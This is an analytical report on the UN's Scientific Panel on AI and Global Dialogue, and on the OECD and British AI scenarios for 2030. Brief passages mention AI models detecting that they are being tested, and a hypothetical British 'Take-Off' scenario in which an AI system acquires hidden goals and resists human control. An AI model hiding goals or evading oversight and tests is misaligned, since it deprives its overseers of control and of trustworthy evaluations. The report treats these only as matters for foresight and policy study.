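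Clause 1 creates the panel. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they represent neither their governments nor their employers. They analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and must produce one summary report a year. They can also issue thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on single subjects, when they think it necessary. The members elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. They may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs update the General Assembly on the panel's work and hear governments' views.

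Clauses 2 and 3 set out how panel members are selected. The UN Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. Governments may nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General only has to give these nominations "due consideration". No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their independence, and members must keep these disclosures up to date.

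Clauses 4 to 7 of the resolution create the Global Dialogue. It meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. Of its seven themes, the closest to comparing national agendas is the compatibility of different approaches to AI governance. For each session, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary. The resolution does not provide for a negotiated declaration at the end of a session.

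Clause 8 is the only clause under which governments have to seek agreement on the substance of AI policy. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.

Clauses 9 to 11 encourage UN agencies to use the work of both bodies when helping countries build AI capacity. They also require the Secretary-General to provide staff from existing resources, and allow governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions if these are public.

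Under clause 12, the General Assembly may decide at the review of the Compact whether the two bodies should continue. That review falls in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The UN describes the panel as a standing body and the Dialogue as annual, but the resolution schedules only two Dialogues, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, so only one more has a firm mandate. For that decision, governments will have two reports and perhaps a handful of briefs to judge the panel by.

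### Why the panel has no plenary

Governments appoint the UN panel's members and listen to its updates, but they do not agree on an outline for its reports or approve the text. The IPCC's member governments do both in their plenary.

An early draft of the resolution gave member states a larger role. CADE, a civil-society project that follows digital diplomacy, described it in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). A committee of 20 would have appointed the panel. Member states would have nominated half of the committee's members, and a "Plenary on AI" would have elected them. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the next draft, in June, contained less detail about both bodies. The final text includes neither the committee nor the plenary.

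Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, gives the most detailed account of the disagreement in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a limited channel for giving the panel administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

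Both sides had reasonable arguments. A government that cannot pay for its own AI research has few other ways to get its questions onto the panel's agenda. But governments have used their powers over the IPCC to delete figures and delay its timetable. The richer countries got most of what they wanted, and the resulting panel can work much faster than the IPCC.

The two sides agreed more easily on independence from technology companies and from the UN. UN agencies with competing mandates on AI also compete for donors' money, and Oweke reports that they lobby governments to strengthen their own position. Governments therefore wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics.

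Statements at the adoption suggest that the compromise left developing countries less satisfied than the EU. According to the United Nations' press summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025), Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, warned others not to mistake the bloc's flexibility for a surrender of its main priorities, which included capacity-building and meaningful participation. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the outcome and recalled that the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first.

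Without a plenary, the panel also had nobody to write its rules. At the IPCC and the biodiversity body IPBES, the plenary decides how to handle conflicts of interest, prepare reports and take decisions. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN panel, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel's leaders to work out the procedures. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel doesn't mention rules of procedure, and neither does the description of working methods at the end of the panel's first report.

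### Members, staff and money

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, about 65 for each place. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, over objections from the United States. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regional groups. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries, eight of them in Africa, have one each. More than 150 UN member states have no national on the panel.

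At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the same scientist now leads both main international assessments of AI.

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Only two members are listed as American, so at least two of these four count toward other countries' totals. The cap on nationality therefore does little to limit the influence of American companies. The cap on affiliation limits it more, because no company can have more than two employees on the panel.

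ODET, the UN's digital technology office, coordinates the panel's secretariat, which also includes staff from other agencies. Oweke reports that governments were unwilling to give ODET the whole task and wanted to draw more widely on UN agencies. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the science and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. Three UN University staff help with drafting and editing, and they answer to the panel on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, have contributed money or other support.

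### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel released its first report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) prepared it in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online. It calls the report preliminary and says wider consultation with outside experts will come later, whereas IPCC drafts go through two rounds of outside review before publication. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page has the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. Many delegations therefore had five days to read a long technical document in a foreign language.

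#### What "broad consensus" means

According to a disclaimer in the report, its content represents "a broad consensus" among the 40 members, and nobody is expected to endorse every point. This standard is weaker than unanimity, and it allowed the panel to finish quickly. One of the Dialogue's co-chairs later called the report the experts' "minimum consensus", but that would contain only what all the members accept, and a broad consensus can include statements that several of them reject.

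The panel describes its task as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. The report does this reasonably well for published research. For example, it cites an American study that found a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish research that found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. But it does not show where the panel's own members disagree, how many hold each view, or why.

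#### Main findings

The report mainly warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than anyone's capacity to measure or control them. On one test of advanced scientific reasoning, the best models' scores rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to around 95 per cent. Such tests are becoming less informative because models may have been trained on the answers, score too close to the maximum, or detect that they are being tested. Developers also design most safety tests of their own products, and governments mainly see the results that companies choose to share.

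This leads to what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose badly if they act early but may be too late if they wait for solid evidence. The panel attributes the idea to the International AI Safety Report. Using existing work this way is sensible, but it means governments should not treat the two reports' agreement on this point as independent confirmation.

AI development is concentrated in a few places. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Companies produced 91 per cent of these models. For some steps in making advanced chips, a single supplier has at least 80 per cent of the world market.

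The panel argues that poorer countries lack the skills, data and institutions to adapt AI systems and check that they work, as well as access to AI. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease, and patients benefited because an existing care network provided treatment afterwards. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

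The design of an AI system can also matter more than access to it. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48 per cent, and a tutoring version that gave guided hints improved it by 127 per cent. But the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed in a later assessment. A ministry that counted only how many students had access to AI would miss this difference.

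According to the report, fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. A forum for comparing national plans would therefore have to help many governments write one first. Otherwise, the comparison would mostly cover rich countries and a few large developing ones.

#### Gaps in the evidence

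The UN panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether gains in productivity on single tasks will add up to growth for whole economies
- what AI will do to jobs
- how far AI helps non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons
- AI's full environmental cost
- the effects of its global supply chain
- whether existing governance measures work
- how individuals' use of AI changes culture and society over time

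The economic forecasts vary widely. At the low end, AI adds less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The report also describes a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, in which most of the disagreement remained even when respondents assumed the same rate of AI progress. Two governments could therefore agree on how fast AI will improve and still expect very different outcomes for their workers. A joint scenario exercise would need to vary how labour markets respond as well as how capable AI becomes.

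The report contains no such scenarios. It sketches one path, from early AI agents in the short term to self-improving systems in the long term, without dates, probabilities or alternatives. The path is therefore too vague to serve as a forecast and of little use for testing plans.

The panel's mandate excludes military AI, which creates another gap. The panel interprets this as also excluding chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military domain. Military and civilian misuse are hard to separate because the same AI abilities may help both an army and a criminal group.

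#### The verdict on existing forums

The report calls structured dialogue between leading developers, governments and scientists "critical". It lists existing venues for this, including the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, standards bodies, the OECD's partnership on AI and the network of AI safety institutes. It concludes that each is "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and that a UN platform is "one promising option" for more continuous dialogue.

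The panel describes the existing forums fairly. Summit hosts change the agenda from year to year, and the other bodies cover one subject or one group of countries. But a UN panel has an obvious interest in finding that the UN should host the discussion, and it does not compare that option with others. The Global Dialogue has some of the same weaknesses, since it meets for two days and has only one more session scheduled.

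### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. The programme, published in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, set aside an hour for the panel's report on the first morning, two hours for government statements, and an hour for other participants. Four thematic discussions followed that afternoon and the next morning, on AI's opportunities and implications, divides between countries, safety, and human rights. Governments had another hour and a half for statements on the second afternoon.

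Sources disagree about how many people came. A co-chair said in the closing session that more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states had registered. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 60 ministers. The higher figures probably include people who registered but didn't attend. Even by the lower count, most of the UN's 193 member states attended.

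#### Ministers read out their plans

The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* (2026), an automatic transcript of the second afternoon, shows that in the governments' segment a co-chair called on ministers one at a time to give prepared statements. The ministers did not question each other. If all 163 delegations had spoken in the time set aside for governments over the two days, each would have had about 77 seconds.

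The statements contained plenty to compare. Germany's minister described building safety into AI from the start as a first principle, and announced a national institute to test advanced systems. Indonesia's minister summed up her government's position as "capacity before compliance". These positions may conflict, but nobody at the Dialogue asked whether they do. If Germany expects developers everywhere to meet safety requirements before they release a system, a country that wants to build its capacity first may see those requirements as a barrier. Or Indonesia's government may object only to rules for which it lacks trained inspectors, in which case German help with training could satisfy both.

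Other ministers talked about differences between national rules. Thailand's minister called fragmentation the greatest risk to public trust in AI and offered his country as a place to test common approaches. Rwanda's minister complained that African companies cannot easily expand when every market has different rules. Indonesia's minister wanted "interoperability, not uniformity". All three might accept national rules that differ but work together, though an analyst would have to find out how much difference each could tolerate, and on which subjects.

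The thematic discussions allowed somewhat more exchange, since they began with panels of speakers. But according to the United Nations description of the first one, governments and others then made remarks they had signed up in advance to give. Governments therefore mostly read out their national AI agendas at the Dialogue. Delegations could also email their statements to the organisers for publication online, so analysts can still compare the agendas, which was not done at the meeting.

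#### What the meeting produced

The co-chairs' summary lists four areas of emerging convergence. Two are the need to close divides and the need to weigh opportunities against risks. The third is that human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* records that civil-society groups had also asked for red lines, including bans on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, but the four areas include no bans.

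For governments seeking help with capacity-building, UN agencies presented an expanded online directory of over 1,000 UN activities on AI, with a page on training and fellowships. Their own analysis, presented in the same session, found that only 87 of the initiatives it covered involved more than one UN body, and that the collection contained far more tools and research papers than training.

#### The second session

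The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. They must hold the consultations on priority areas that clause 8 requires. These consultations are a better chance than the two-day meeting to learn why governments' priorities differ, because the co-chairs can talk to delegations for months and ask follow-up questions. The resolution doesn't require the co-chairs to compare national plans, but they could choose to do so.

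### Criticisms of the panel

#### Independence from companies and governments

Two days after the panel presented its report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers could not check whether the panel was independent. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the idea.

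Tucker and colleagues first complain that the report names its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and that it contains no declarations of the members' individual interests. They stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. The panel can reply that members must disclose their interests to the UN, and that their legal status as UN experts forbids them to take instructions from governments or anyone else. The IPCC also keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them, and the resolution creates no such committee for the UN panel. Four of the panel's members work for large technology companies, so publishing the declarations would benefit the panel considerably and do it little harm.

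They also call it unclear whether governments filter the panel's text, as they do the IPCC's summaries. The resolution gives governments no power to approve reports, and the UN says it does not review the findings, which is fairly reassuring. Governments could still exert pressure through funding, appointments, or decisions about renewing the panel. The panel has also offered to take on new tasks from member states, which could give governments some of the influence over its agenda that the richer countries had opposed.

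A third complaint is that the report criticises companies for assessing themselves but relies on evidence from companies and groups close to them. For example, its account of how well new models find software flaws draws partly on publications by Anthropic, which built one of the models. The panel has limited choice, because it does no research itself and cannot compel anyone to hand over data. But it could state beside each important figure who produced it and whether anyone else had checked it. The standard terms for confidence and uncertainty that Tucker and colleagues suggest, like those the IPCC uses, would also help.

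The panel's choice of subjects is harder to judge. According to Tucker and colleagues, the report gives too much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems, a balance that matches the research interests of some prominent members. The report's contents only partly support this criticism. Five of the eight sections in the main chapter on evidence cover languages, unequal capacity, the conditions for useful AI, the information environment and human rights. But the report does not explain how the panel chose or ranked its subjects, so readers cannot tell whether the balance reflects the evidence or the members' interests.

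Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its methods, including how it handles minority views and what counts as consensus. They also call for records of its deliberations, pooled funding, and a clearer separation from ODET, which has its own policy aims. Publishing the methods should come first, because it costs almost nothing and the panel can do it without asking governments.

#### The definition of AI

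Salvaggio (2026) raises a different objection in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He compares the panel's definition with three earlier ones and finds that people have gradually disappeared from the definitions.

| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | How it describes autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
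| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems vary in autonomy |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| UN panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | Systems have varying degrees of autonomy |

The panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and learn from experience. Salvaggio argues that this language treats AI as an independent actor and draws attention away from the companies that decide what it does. Governments that borrow the definition might write policies that hold nobody responsible.

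Salvaggio is right that the wording is loose, and "experience" is a misleading word for a collection of text and images. But the practical danger seems smaller than he suggests. The EU AI Act's definition also omits human-defined objectives, yet other articles of the Act place legal duties on the companies that provide AI systems. As he acknowledges, the panel's report also attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

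The looseness of the panel's definition causes a more immediate problem for comparing national agendas. To tell whether two laws cover the same systems, analysts need a definition precise enough to decide borderline cases, such as a simple program that scores loan applications. The panel's definition, which it introduces with "broadly speaking", would not settle many of those cases.

#### The lack of recommendations

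The panel gives governments a long list of problems but does not advise them what to do. This is a real drawback for a small ministry with no experts of its own. Such a ministry may learn from the report that it cannot test advanced AI systems, but still not know whether to train staff, join a regional institute or rely on another country's tests. The co-chairs argue that advice would politicise the evidence, and the resolution also forbids the panel from being prescriptive.

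The report does not follow this rule strictly. For example, it states that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, which is in effect a policy recommendation. Listeners can also turn a description into advice. In the closing session at Geneva, a co-chair of the Dialogue told delegates that the panel had asked them not to wait for certainty before acting, although the evidence dilemma describes a risk in acting early as well as in waiting.

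One table in the report follows the rule and is still useful. It compares four degrees of openness in AI models, from fully proprietary systems to ones that anybody can help develop. As models become more open, outsiders gain control over them and developers lose nearly all ability to prevent misuse. A health ministry choosing software for its hospitals could use that comparison whatever its priorities. The panel could do the same for the small ministry's choice by comparing the costs of national testing, a regional institute and reliance on foreign tests, and the risks each would miss.

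## What do published scenarios say about AI in 2030?

In February 2026 the OECD released four scenarios to 2030 that differ in how fast AI improves. In June the British government released five for the same period, which also differ in who controls AI, how safe it is, what happens to jobs and how well countries cooperate. A Russian-led network had presented its own study, with researchers from 36 countries, in late 2025. The UN panel's first report contained no scenarios.

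### The OECD's four scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) bases its scenarios on a review of the research, interviews with nine experts, foresight methods such as scanning for early signs of change, and existing trends extended to 2030. The experts worked in Europe, Asia and the Americas, and included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios.

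Which of the four paths AI takes depends on questions nobody can yet answer. Making models larger and training them on more data may or may not keep improving them. Training in step-by-step reasoning works well in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, but it may not carry over to other work. Electricity, chips, data or money could run short, although one estimate in the paper is that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4.

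| Scenario | What happens after 2025 | What AI needs from people in 2030 | Length of software tasks AI can do in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Current methods reach their limits | Detailed prompts, context and checking | 4 hours | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Gains continue but shrink | Clearly defined tasks, review of important decisions | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
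| Progress continues | Gains match those of 2020 to 2025 | General direction and limits | 24 days | Computer chips over five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Gains speed up, partly because AI helps to develop AI | Collaboration where necessary | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

The task lengths use a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Each length is the time a human expert would need for a task that AI completes in about half of its attempts. A day here means 24 hours of work, so 24 days is 576 hours, or about 14 weeks in a full-time job.

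Hobbs and colleagues started from a task length of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. If progress stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress continues, there is time for about eight doublings by mid-2030, and 137 × 2⁸ minutes is roughly 24 days. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last, so there is time for only four or five.

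In the accelerating scenario, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The doubling times then add up to no more than 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, so the formula gives infinitely long tasks before the end of 2031. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this absurd result by stopping the projection at one month, where they think the measure is no longer useful. They call the 10 per cent figure "relatively arbitrary". With 30 per cent, the same future would arrive in 2027, and with 3 per cent, in 2034.

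#### Nine abilities and eight variants

The OECD also rates AI on nine abilities, from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The abilities are language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, monitoring one's own reasoning, learning and memory, vision, handling objects, and acting independently as a robot. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine, and these scores stay the same if progress stalls. If progress continues, six abilities reach 4, while social interaction and the two physical abilities, handling objects and acting as a robot, reach only 3. Even if progress accelerates, the physical abilities reach only 4.

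Each scenario has two variants in which some abilities advance faster or slower than expected:

- **Stalls:** AI becomes a better narrow tool for work such as coding, or a simple agent that can check its own progress.
- **Slows:** simple robots cope with changing surroundings, or AI remains poor at social interaction.
- **Continues:** AI is forgetful and learns little on the job, or is useful only for digital work.
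- **Accelerates:** AI matches humans on all nine abilities, or exceeds them on every ability except the two physical ones.

The variants may be more useful than the main scenarios for comparing governments' plans. For example, two countries might both expect AI progress to continue at the same rate, but one depends on call centres and the other on clothing factories. If AI is useful only for digital work, the first could lose much of its income while the second keeps most of its factory jobs, so their plans should differ.

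#### Why the paper gives no probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios because they could not rule any out based on the evidence. The experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions.

But a finance ministry must decide how much to spend preparing for each scenario, and without probabilities, four scenarios described at similar length can look equally likely. The paper gives some guidance on likelihood. The experts expected levels of performance in 2030 that matched the slowing and continuing scenarios, though all of them thought a wide range was plausible. Hobbs and colleagues also call at least some further innovation likely, which counts against a complete stall.

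#### Which governments took part

According to a notice at the front, the paper should not be reported as representing the official views of the OECD, its members or the members of the Global Partnership on AI. Hobbs and colleagues thank nine delegations for their insights, six from OECD members (Greece, Israel, Slovenia, Spain, Türkiye and the United Kingdom) and three from non-members (Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia). The list includes neither the United States nor China.

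### How Britain reduced 32 futures to five

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, built its first set of AI scenarios quickly in 2023 to be ready for the Bletchley Park summit. It consulted more than 70 experts. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) explains the method, which an international body could copy.

The team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: what AI can do, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and the geopolitical context. It then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each. In the geopolitical context, for example, countries either share resources and align their regulations, or withhold resources, regulate in different directions and face more conflict. Taking one outcome for each of the five uncertainties gives 32 possible futures.

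Many of these futures make little sense, so the team checked whether each outcome could coexist with every outcome of the other four uncertainties, which makes 40 pairs. As a hypothetical example, if experts thought AI able to set its own goals and act in the physical world could not coexist with very low use, the team would remove every future containing that pair. The other three uncertainties could still take either value, so this would remove 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 futures. The tests left 13 futures. Experts voted on these to help GO-Science pick five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", and the team wrote a detailed story for each.

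Testing pairs of outcomes for consistency is useful in a group that disagrees, because a delegate who wants to know why a future is missing can ask which pair ruled it out and argue about that pair. The organisers would have to publish their judgement on each pair, whereas GO-Science's methodology chapter gives only the totals. The vote is harder to defend in an international forum, because a future that worried only a few small countries could pass every consistency test and still lose if most voters found it uninteresting.

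The choice of uncertainties matters even more, because it comes first and nobody can vote for a future that depends on an uncertainty the organisers left out. GO-Science admits that allowing only two outcomes for each is "unrealistically binary". Even so, a sixth uncertainty would have doubled the number of futures to 64, which gives organisers a practical reason to leave some out.

### The British scenarios of 2026

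In June 2026, GO-Science worked with Britain's AI Security Institute and technology ministry to replace its first set of scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The new set uses six critical uncertainties, because it treats job losses separately instead of as part of AI use. It rewrites four of the old scenarios and replaces the fifth with a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth. The first set had deliberately included no largely favourable future.

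In GO-Science's scenarios, AI capability follows one of three trajectories. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. GO-Science also scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. For example, a 5 for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a 5 for job displacement means AI mainly replaces workers.

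| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI reaches the same level of capability in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios. In Slow Burn, the United States keeps a narrow lead and defences against misuse mostly hold. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download and modify nearly catch up with the best private ones. Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe, and attackers generally have the advantage. In Take-Off, the leading American system has acquired hidden goals and resists human control, but its operators dismiss warnings because China is close behind.

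The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios also have the same level of AI capability but lead to very different economies. In the first, employers keep people involved in most tasks, new jobs appear and unemployment stays stable. In the second, most firms automate whatever staff can do remotely, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. The OECD's scenarios cannot show this difference because they describe what AI can do but not how it affects jobs. The UN panel noted a similar disagreement among economists and forecasters.

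The scenarios are also written from Britain's point of view. In Transformation Economy, profits flow abroad and Britain becomes more dependent on the United States, where officials might regard the same events as a success. Governments that shared a set of scenarios would therefore each need to write their own account of what each one meant for them.

Britain's health department has done something similar within one country. It assumed advanced AI and redefined the other uncertainties for hospitals and care. For example, it redefined global cooperation as whether Britain builds or buys its AI and how much it influences international standards. Officials then picked three of the five scenarios and checked them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. Another country's health ministry could follow the same steps but might start from different uncertainties, such as whether AI works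 in the languages its patients speak.

### AI Horizons

The AI Alliance Network, which Russia helped to set up in 2024, ran the AI Horizons project and presented it as a response to Western dominance in AI scenario work. Gulf News' *AI Alliance Network expands globally with launch of landmark report* (2025), a piece of branded content, reports 21 sessions, 32 interviews and contributions from more than 270 researchers in 36 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Ethiopia. Alexander Vedyakhin, who chairs the supervisory board of the network's Russian member, complained that single institutions or countries usually write AI scenarios and leave many nations behind.

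The British set fits his description. Officials from 13 British government bodies attended the workshops for the 2026 edition, and most of the outside experts named by GO-Science work for British or American organisations.

AI Horizons also had close ties to one government, Russia's. AI Alliance (2025) describes the sessions as the work of that government, acting through its agency for AI research. HSE University, which hosted a workshop, says it followed a decree by President Putin and aimed to find promising directions for research. IT-Online quotes Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Chernyshenko, who linked the work to the national goal of technological leadership and said it was based on ten research tracks.

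By these accounts, the study was closer to a research agenda than to a set of scenarios for testing policy. Its list of participants still shows that researchers from China and many developing countries were willing to join an international exercise on the future of AI, at least when their countries had reasonable relations with the host government.

### How the sets treat international cooperation

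In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues treat relations between countries as one of several background influences on technical progress. They note that geopolitical fragmentation could restrict access to computing power, data and skilled people, which might slow AI down, or trigger large national investments, which might speed it up. But none of the four scenarios specifies how far governments cooperate. An official can use them to test whether a plan would still work if AI progressed faster, but not if a neighbouring country stopped exporting chips.

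Cooperation varies across the British scenarios, but three of the five score only 1 or 2. Even at the top score, countries still compete and build military AI, though they agree on shared standards. In the best outcome of the 2023 version, countries shared resources and aligned their regulations, and there was less conflict in the world. GO-Science's guidance on unexpected shocks now uses universal support for safety standards as an example of something planners do not expect.

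Experts surveyed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* are similarly pessimistic. They expect governance to fragment and governments to adopt competing standards for frontier AI. Governments that want to know what cooperation would require may still learn the most by examining the scenario these experts least expect. AI Alliance reports that participants in AI Horizons stressed the importance of cooperation on data and regulation.

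In the British scenario Augmented Growth, serious AI incidents prompt the EU, the Five Eyes intelligence allies and others to set common standards, but in Open Frontier, another of the British scenarios, cooperation stays low despite serious incidents. A forum could investigate why, though the likely reason is that American companies lead in Augmented Growth, while in Open Frontier Chinese systems dominate many markets and Western rules have little influence over them. If so, accidents alone will not bring governments together. A government outside the Western alliances might also see the standards in Augmented Growth as rules that others had written for it.

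None of the five British scenarios combines a take-off in capability with strong cooperation. GO-Science expects rapid gains to encourage an arms race, although it acknowledges that they could also push countries to cooperate. The omission is understandable in such a small set, but an international forum would probably want to study this combination most.

GO-Science left new British policies out of its scenarios so that officials could test their own ideas, and it treated the behaviour of other countries mostly as a given. But if American, Chinese and European officials used a scenario together, giving cooperation a fixed score would remove the choices they had come to explore. The organisers could instead fix how capable AI is, how many chips are available and whether an accident occurs, then let the participants decide how to respond to one another.

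### How the scenarios compare with events

The OECD paper uses evidence up to October 2025. In its stalling scenario, the best AI systems can complete four-hour software tasks in 2030. According to a METR estimate cited by GO-Science, the best systems could already complete 12-hour tasks about half the time in February 2026, when the OECD published the paper. By late 2026, the scenario was out of date on AI's software abilities.

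The other three scenarios also started too slowly. At a doubling time of seven months, a system that could handle 137-minute tasks in October 2025 would reach 12 hours after about 17 months, in early 2027, or after nearly 16 months on the accelerating path. Part of the gap comes from a low starting point, since the paper elsewhere gives 217 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. But even from 217 minutes, both paths would take about a year. Most of the experts' expectations had pointed to the two middle scenarios, so a government that treated those expectations as rough probabilities would have prepared for slower progress in software than occurred.

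GO-Science's figures show the same acceleration. METR's estimate rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or about one every three months. The evidence annex in the same publication still gives a doubling time of seven months.

These figures are for software tasks with results that are easy to check, and for a 50 per cent success rate, which is too low for many jobs. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that the task lengths would be five to ten times shorter at an 80 per cent success rate, which would reduce 12 hours to between one and two and a half. The figures also provide little evidence about robots or social skills, for which the stalling scenario may have been more accurate.

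Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. A government that wants to prepare for a plateau should keep the scenario but replace its description of AI with a description of current systems.

The British scenarios do not fill this gap, because even the lowest capability score describes AI that is substantially better in 2030 than in mid-2026. GO-Science also lists continued improvement among its key findings. That forecast is reasonable, but a finance ministry about to borrow heavily for data centres also needs to know what happens if it is wrong.

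The two sets are also not independent. The three British trajectories closely resemble the OECD's slowing, continuing and accelerating scenarios. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, was one of GO-Science's outside experts. Britain's AI Security Institute contributed to both projects, and both use METR's measurements. An international body could ask a separate team, using different data, to write at least one of its scenarios.

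## How can governments work through AI scenarios together?

Officials can check one country's plan against the OECD or British scenarios on their own, but a joint exercise needs a procedure that several governments accept. Neither the UN panel nor the Global Dialogue has one. Organisers could build one from methods that transport planners, think tanks and governments have already tried.

### The steps of a joint exercise

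Officials first have to agree on a question that gives everyone the same decision and the same date, such as "Which agreements on frontier AI should our governments seek before 2030?" A question like "What should we do about AI?" is too broad to test anything. Officials should choose the question because they know which decisions are coming, but scientists can warn them if research would do little to help answer it.

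The group then chooses its critical uncertainties. In March 2025, a Canadian think tank ran a workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The workshop, described in *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota), used three uncertainties: how fast AI's abilities grow, how reliably people can control AI systems, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are.

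Experts may disagree about which futures deserve attention. In June 2024, some members of the OECD's expert group on AI futures wanted more work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people across a broad range of tasks. Others thought the subject already received too much attention, according to OECD (2024). One member suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities advance dramatically and everything else stays the same. A forum doesn't have to settle such disputes, because it can include one future that each camp takes seriously.

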